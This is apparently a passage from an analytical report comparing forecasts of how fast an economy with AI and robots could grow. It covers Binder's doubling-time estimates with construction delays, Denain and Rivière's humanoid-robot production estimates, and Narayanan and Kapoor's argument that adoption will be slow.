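| What the estimate includes | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| Fastest-growing mix of industries, no construction delays | 0.9 |
| The same, with construction delays and costlier mining | 1.2 |
| The same, with part of the output going to consumption | 2.2 |
| First doubling of energy output from today's economy, no construction delays | 2.4 |
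| The same, with plausible construction delays and saving | 4 to 5 |
| Fastest-growing mix, after production methods change | 0.3 to 0.7 |

In a typical case with delays, energy output takes 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second.

In the last row, firms can change how they make things. An automated mine needs no offices, canteens or drivers' cabs. Firms might also choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year. And they could go back to older methods. A 1947 steel mill used more workers than a modern one but less equipment per ton of steel, which is an advantage when robots are cheap.

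These changes bring the doubling time down to between four and eight months. Removing offices is the safest assumption. The estimate for cheaper machines is much weaker, because Binder got his upper limits on how far each kind of machine could be cut back from the AI model Claude, without measurements to support them. He doubts that firms could reach those limits.

### What delays do to the growth rate

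Buildings and machines can't produce anything while they are under construction. In its simplest form, Binder's treatment of this delay is

g = r × exp(−g × L),

where r is the growth rate without delays and L is the average number of years between making a piece of equipment and putting it to use. The growth rate appears on both sides because waiting costs more in a fast-growing economy, where the same equipment could have been making more equipment.

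L, the average time that a factory's components sit idle before it opens, is shorter than the construction time. If a factory takes a year to build, the first steel beam sits idle for a year and the last machine for almost no time, so the average is about six months. Binder uses six months for buildings and about one month for equipment. These values roughly match the pace at which Chinese firms build car factories.

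His first calculations leave out the time new plants take to reach full output. A later version includes some start-up time for 19 industries, among them steel and chipmaking, but in its main case he cuts that time to about a third of today's and removes the time for permits. He assumes that other new plants reach full output as soon as they open.

The ramp can be added to the 100-machine economy, where r is 0.7, by lengthening the average delay. A plant whose output rises steadily from zero to full over two years loses about one year of output, so the average delay grows by a year. The table uses the construction and ramp times of the invented eight-year plant, first with the improvements AI might bring and then without them.

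| Construction | Ramp | Average delay (years) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 year | None | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 2 years | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Even with the old construction and ramp-up times, the economy would double every 2.2 years, far faster than any economy has grown. Binder's main conclusion therefore doesn't require AI to build or start up each factory much faster. It depends much more on robots replacing the workers and on owners being able to keep reinvesting what the factories make.

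A firm waiting for a permit, by contrast, has not yet bought its machines, so the wait costs little if the firm applies early enough. But when an economy doubles every year, so does the number of applications. An office that handles 1,000 this year would receive 32,000 five years from now. A refusal is worse than a wait, because the firm cannot avoid it by planning ahead.

The tables can also hide a shortage of one particular part. They divide the economy into about 400 industries, each covering thousands of products, so a table may show plenty of machinery even when a missing gear or mirror is holding up production. Binder keeps imports at their present level, so an American economy growing on its own would have to learn to make many things it now buys abroad. His model leaves out the time this learning would take, which is a catch-up delay like the ones in chipmaking. He doubts that chips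 would hold up growth, since they are a small share of all equipment, but he has not studied the question in detail. Parts that make up a small share of the cost can still cause long delays, as the mirrors for China's EUV machine show.

### Wartime factories and precision gears

Denain and Rivière estimated robot production from the factories and parts it would need. They assumed that ordinary people manage the expansion and that robots don't yet help to build robots. They also looked at earlier cases in which a sudden need forced manufacturers to expand. The second and third columns of the table show one year's output as a multiple of the previous year's. The last column converts the third into a doubling time.

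| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Doubling time after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 |
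| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 |

In several of these cases, human workers doubled the output of a product in less time than Binder's whole economy would take to double its output. They could because governments diverted factories, steel and workers from other goods. A carmaker that switches to tanks makes fewer cars, so the figures measure how fast one industry can grow at the expense of others.

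Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because so few robots were made and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity.

Floor space and staff should not be serious obstacles. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. The factories would take time to open, though, so a sudden rise in demand would add little output in its first year.

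Precision gears are harder to get, since a humanoid contains 20 to 40 sets of them. On current plans, gear makers should double their output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think gear makers could increase output 10- to 30-fold if demand jumped, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become far more useful at the end of 2027, and ask how many humanoids manufacturers could be making per year by the end of 2030. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think anything above 15 million would need unusual luck. Wartime growth rates alone would have suggested 10 to 30 million, so considering factories and gears lowered the estimate by half or more.

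Going from 16,000 to between 5 and 10 million in five years means doubling about every seven months. A new product can grow that fast for a while because it starts from almost nothing. AI managers might find more gear makers or design a robot that needs fewer gears. But the forecast already includes a large expansion of gear production, so better management alone might not raise the forecast much.

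### Why adoption could take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI to change the economy gradually even if its abilities keep improving fast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of an AI method from the development of products that use it, firms' decisions to adopt those products, and the products' spread through society (diffusion). Diffusion may require new laws and ways of organizing firms, and they argue that it is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. That includes many factories, since a wrong furnace setting can kill people.

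Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that some of these changes would take decades and that this "has little to do with the rate of AI capability improvement". In slides for the World Bank, he uses the electrification of factories as an example. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and most of the benefit came once they rearranged the whole factory.

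The roboticist Rodney Brooks adds that hardware takes even longer to adopt than software. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, and people began to think such cars were practical only after a race in 2007. His example is limited evidence of slow adoption, because for most of those 20 years the cars could not drive well enough. That delay was largely cognitive, and better AI could have shortened it.

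Binder replies that slow diffusion would postpone rapid growth by a few years but not prevent it. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, because a firm can give them work without rebuilding everything around them. Owners of old factories don't have to change if somebody else builds new ones. In a simple version of his model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of national income into fully automated factories, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 percent. A small group of enthusiastic investors would therefore be enough to start rapid growth, provided that nobody stopped them.

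Governments might well try to ban automated factories. Binder thinks that a ban in one place would move the factories to another, and that any country that allowed them would soon be much richer than its neighbours. This may be right in the long run, but a country that welcomes automated factories still needs machines to start with. Dutch and American controls on chipmaking equipment have slowed China for years, even though China has far more industry than most countries that might host such factories.

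He also considers tasks that AI can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers from the other 19 could take it up, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This argument holds if the workers can learn the task quickly. If the law requires a licensed engineer to approve each new boiler, and a licence takes four years, the economy could run out of engineers long before output grew 20-fold.

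In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI can't remove these limits by improving itself, because the limits are outside the technology. They have often found that AI speeds up parts of a job that weren't the bottleneck, while the actual bottlenecks depend on regulation or other outside constraints. They also warn against confusing access to AI with use of it. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day.

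They admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that, but by November 2026 Kavukcuoglu was calling it a major factor in Google DeepMind's progress. Their argument about factories depends less on this than their argument about software, because a smarter AI would still need permission to run a chemical plant.

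In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan repeat that the need to develop new products and change working practices, along with regulation, slows AI's effect on jobs. But they note that an attacker can use AI to do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt it. A government that wanted automated arms factories could likewise order them without persuading thousands of cautious firms, much as Stalin put the atomic bomb ahead of everything else. It would still have to get the factories built and working.

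### Which delays each forecast keeps

The forecasts are easier to compare if we sort their assumptions by the cognitive, physical and institutional parts of a catch-up delay. Kapoor and Narayanan give no building times, so their column shows only how they think about each part.

| Part of the delay | Forethought | Binder | Denain and Rivière | Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the product | Left out | Left out, since industries use known methods | Left out, since capable robots already exist | AI may shorten it |
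| Construction | One to two years, then faster | About a year, or less | 6 to 12 months in China, two years or more in the West | Not estimated |
| Learning to run the plant | Left out | Left out at first, later shortened | Partly included in the time to open a factory | Slow, because practice and safety matter |
| Finance | Left out | Investors rush in | Unlimited money | Not estimated |
| Permits and politics | Left out | May postpone growth but not stop it | Partly included in Western building times | The main source of delay |

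The forecasts therefore contradict each other less than their dates suggest. Binder works out what machines could do if people allowed it and every necessary product were already familiar. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly discuss whether people will allow it. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly wrote that Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

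None of the forecasts estimates how long AI would take to master a particular difficult product, which is what Epoch AI has asked for. Growth figures can't replace such an estimate, because an economy could grow a hundredfold whether or not anyone had built a given technology.

Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt, also by Binder. He designed a very simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robots, and found that it could double within weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* explains that if making a solar panel uses as much energy as the panel produces in ten days, an economy running on such panels can't grow by more than a tenth of its size per day, so it needs at least a week to double, however cheap everything else becomes.

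A similar estimate for EUV mirrors would need the number of polishing machines the AI controls, the time each mirror takes and the number of attempts required. If a mirror takes six months, each attempt depends on the result of the one before, and the AI succeeds on the fifth, the process takes two and a half years. In that time, an economy with Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years would have doubled twice but still could not make its own EUV machines.
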